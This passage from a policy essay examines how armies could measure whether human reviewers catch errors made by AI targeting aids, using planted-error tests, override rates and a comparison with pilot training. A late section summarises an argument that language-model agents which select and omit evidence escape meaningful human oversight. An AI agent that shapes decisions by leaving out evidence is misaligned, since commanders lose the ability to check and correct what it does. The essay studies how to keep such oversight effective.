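Suppose testers plant 20 errors in an exercise and the staff catches 15, or 75 per cent. With so few errors, luck has a large effect on the score. Statisticians express this with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. One good method for small tests is the Wilson interval. If a staff catches a share p of n errors, the ends of the interval are

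(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If the staff catches 15 out of 20 errors, the interval runs from about 53 to 89 per cent, so it might miss anywhere from about one in nine errors to nearly half. If it catches 150 out of 200, the score is still 75 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 69 to 80 per cent. The table shows how this affects a pass mark of 80 per cent.

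| | 20 planted errors | 200 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the staff must catch to pass | 16 | 160 |
| Chance that a staff with a true catch rate of 70 per cent passes | 24 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Chance that a staff with a true catch rate of 85 per cent fails | 17 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Errors the staff must catch for the whole interval to be above 70 per cent | 19 | 153 |

With 20 errors, almost a quarter of the weaker staffs would pass and a sixth of the better ones would fail. If the weaker staffs could retake the test as often as they liked, most would eventually pass. A ministry could instead require the whole interval to be above a minimum, as in the last row. Staffs would then need a nearly perfect score to pass a small test, which gives the army a good reason to run a larger one.

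Larger tests take time. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a test with 200 errors needs 2,000 target files. At ten minutes per file, that is about 333 hours of work, or about 17 hours for each of 20 reviewers. The army could spread the files over several months, but the score would then be an average for a period in which people's skills may have changed. Each reviewer would also see only ten errors, too few to measure that person's performance well.

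The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and about equally hard to catch. Ten trucks with the same outdated record are closer to one error than to ten. Testers should also report errors of commission and omission separately, because a staff that caught every false label could reach 80 per cent overall while missing most of the families the software overlooked.

### What override rates can show

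Counting how often reviewers reject the software's advice in real work takes much less work than running a test, but a low override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the software's errors. Suppose two staffs each reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2 per cent. The first staff's software made 20 errors, and the reviewers caught all of them. The second staff's software made 100, and the reviewers caught 20 and approved the other 80.

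A high rejection rate does not prove that staff are using good judgement either, because the rejected recommendations may have been sound. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that a rule that addresses only excessive trust could lead developers to encourage people to correct the software too often. The model clause on measurement therefore also requires staff to approve most of the sound recommendations.

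Changes in the override rate are more useful. If it falls from 6 to 1 per cent in a year, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking, and auditors could plant errors to find out which. They could also ask a second team with other sources to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, as laboratories do with negative smears. Reviewers who know their superiors dislike a low override rate may reject a few targets for show. If so, a second team that also examined the rejected targets would find them about as sound as the approved ones.

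### What armies can learn from pilots

Airline pilots have to practise without much of their automation. The US rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Pilots*, requires every pilot to complete exercises in an advanced simulator, including flying a departure and an arrival by hand, coping with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a stall. Pilots must repeat most of them every 24 months, and recovery from a bounced landing every 36.

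The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives more detailed, non-binding advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022). It recommends that airlines let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow. It advises against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence, and warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's skill. By that standard, the model clause's monthly interval for practice is a guess, and the six-monthly test without the software should be used to judge whether monthly practice is enough.

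An army could write a similar list for analysts, who might search unmarked footage for launchers, build a target file from the original intelligence, or work out who lives in a building without the software's estimate. The ministry would have to choose the skills that reviewers need to check the tool, and accept that staff would process fewer targets while they practised. If analysts repeat the same exercise every month, their scores on it may rise while their results on new cases fall.

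Aviation also shows how a practice rule can become a formality. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA had encouraged airlines in 2013 to allow more manual flying but had not checked whether they did. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. Airlines did not have to comply with the current training rule until 2019, so the audit doesn't show how well that rule works.

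The comparison with pilots is weak in three ways. A pilot who flies badly by hand can see it at once on the instruments, but an analyst who misjudges what is in a truck may never find out. Enemies also change their vehicles and hiding places, so analysts may learn the wrong signs from last year's exercise, whereas the laws of flight stay the same. Finally, the FAA is separate from the airlines it regulates, while an army usually inspects itself.

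The biggest difference is that manual-flying practice mainly prepares pilots to take over from the automation, whereas a target reviewer has to notice mistakes while the software appears to be working. The nearest equivalent in a cockpit is monitoring, and the auditors found that pilots' training in it was weak. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they examined specifically mentioned monitoring, although an earlier study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out. The auditors mentioned a better method, measuring whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings, which is close to a planted-error test.

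### When a staff fails

A duty to suspend the software is the hardest clause to apply in a war, because the staff may no longer be able to work well without it. The ministry therefore has to decide in advance what a staff that fails the test may still do. It could turn off the ranking and recommendations but keep the map on, or let another staff review the targets. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision aid. A staff that passes only in open country could then keep using the software there but not in towns.

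During a suspension, the army will miss some targets and leave some threats in place. The clause will fail if exceptions become routine or if commanders postpone tests they expect to fail. Requiring the ministry to report the number of exceptions and overdue tests to parliament would reveal both problems, and the ministry could do this without disclosing any scores.

### Speed, extra work and empty procedure

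An enemy that accepts none of these limits may strike first. First judgements and caseload limits can delay an attack, though tests and practice need not. Adding reviewers would recover some of the lost speed. If each reviewer were limited to 20 targets a day, an army would need 25 reviewers to handle 500 targets a day, plus enough people to approve the targets. An army that has not trained those people before a war will have to attack fewer targets.

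Some exceptions are reasonable. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A crew under rocket fire could then skip the first judgement and explain why afterwards. But commanders could describe every target as urgent, so the exception should apply only to threats that have just appeared, not to a building that has been in a database for ten years. Even then, some launchers will escape because a reviewer took longer, and people may die as a result. The limits are justified only if they prevent enough wrongful attacks to outweigh this harm, which is another reason to measure their effect.

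Kahn objects that compulsory human control can add to the load on people under stress and make accidents more likely. This is a good argument against making reviewers fill in another form for each target. An army could test each clause by running the same exercise with and without the extra step it requires, and drop the step if staff catch no more errors with it. It would need to repeat the comparison for different jobs, because automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

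A staff can also make the test meaningless by rehearsing the answers. Testers from outside the command should use new errors each time and give little warning. If the staff scores much higher on errors from earlier tests, it has learned the answers.

### Can any reviewer control an AI agent?

All these clauses assume that a reviewer with enough time, skill and evidence can make a difference. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that, whatever users do, this is false for language-model agents that combine sensor data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle.

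Her argument starts with four features that make these agents useful. They can act on their own initiative, for instance by sending a drone for a second look without asking an operator. They can interpret reports and orders in plain language. They can divide a commander's goal into smaller ones and change their priority as the situation develops. They can use their memory of earlier events to assess new ones. In each case the software makes choices that a person would otherwise make, including when to consult a person.

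Davidovic then proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why an attack happened. She argues that the commander's broad intentions and the data that identified the target usually explain why one target was attacked rather than another. If an agent interprets the intentions and selects the data, the commander's approval explains very little. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who signs a charge against an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved the alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

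She thinks the judgement people exercise when they design and test the agent is too remote from the attack. She also argues that people supervising the agent as it works couldn't follow its decisions without help from another AI system, because it makes too many too fast.

The premise that armies will use such agents is plausible but partly a forecast. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management program from the American company Anduril, and she acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. She also quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but this stated intention doesn't show that Pentagon staffs use such agents now.

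Davidovic's premise about evidence is strong when reviewers see only what the agent gives them. But the prosecutor could have ordered a separate investigation, and a commander with an independent source could do the same. One could also object that human analysts have always selected evidence for commanders, but she has a good answer, which is that a human judgement still explains the attack in that case.

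An army could test whether reviewers can correct an agent's choices. Testers could make the agent leave out the forty mornings when the truck delivered flour, and count how often the staff catches such omissions. If the staff caught 80 per cent of them, its judgement would explain why those trucks were not attacked, and Davidovic's conclusion would be too strong for that staff and that agent. If it caught 5 per cent, she would be right about them, and the army should not count the staff's approval as a safeguard. The test would not settle the question for people who want human judgement for the sake of responsibility or human dignity, because those reasons do not depend on how many omissions the staff catches.

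The agent's memory is a bigger problem for the test. An agent that a staff tested in June may treat the same truck differently in July because of what it has stored since, even though nobody has updated the software. An army could freeze the memory between tests, but that would make the agent less useful.

Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces already use some of these agents. She prefers new tests (including tests of people and machines together), controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. The model clauses would allow a narrower restriction than a ban, because an army would have to give up only the agents with which its staff could not pass the tests.

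### Directive, contract or international text

A national directive is the most direct route, because it can order a commander to limit caseloads, hold tests and stop using a tool. It could also build on existing rules. The amendments that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose would bring decision aids into the American directive, and British project teams already have to set acceptance criteria. Both would still need a catch rate and regular retests. But the ministry that writes the directive can also waive or repeal it, or hide the test results. A tester who reports to parliament as well as to the ministry would make that harder.

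Procurement terms can ensure that the software has the functions the other clauses depend on. The buyer could require a program that hides its advice until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, logs the time spent on each target and accepts planted errors in exercises. These functions are easier to demand before buying the software than afterwards. But a contract binds the supplier, who cannot make analysts practise or tell a general to slow down. The supplier also shouldn't write the test, since it would profit from an easy one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a weak argument against using procurement terms, because it concerned limits a supplier wanted to place on its customer, whereas here the customer would set the terms.

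Only an international text could also constrain an enemy, and only if the enemy complied. The November 2026 review conference gave UN negotiators two more years to work on an instrument on autonomous weapons, so decision aids would probably need a separate text. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because a state could plant obvious errors in its tests and then report an excellent catch rate. Allies that share target lists have more reason to be honest with each other, since they rely on each other's checks. NATO members that use Maven could therefore start with a common test in which one member's analysts plant the errors for another member to catch.
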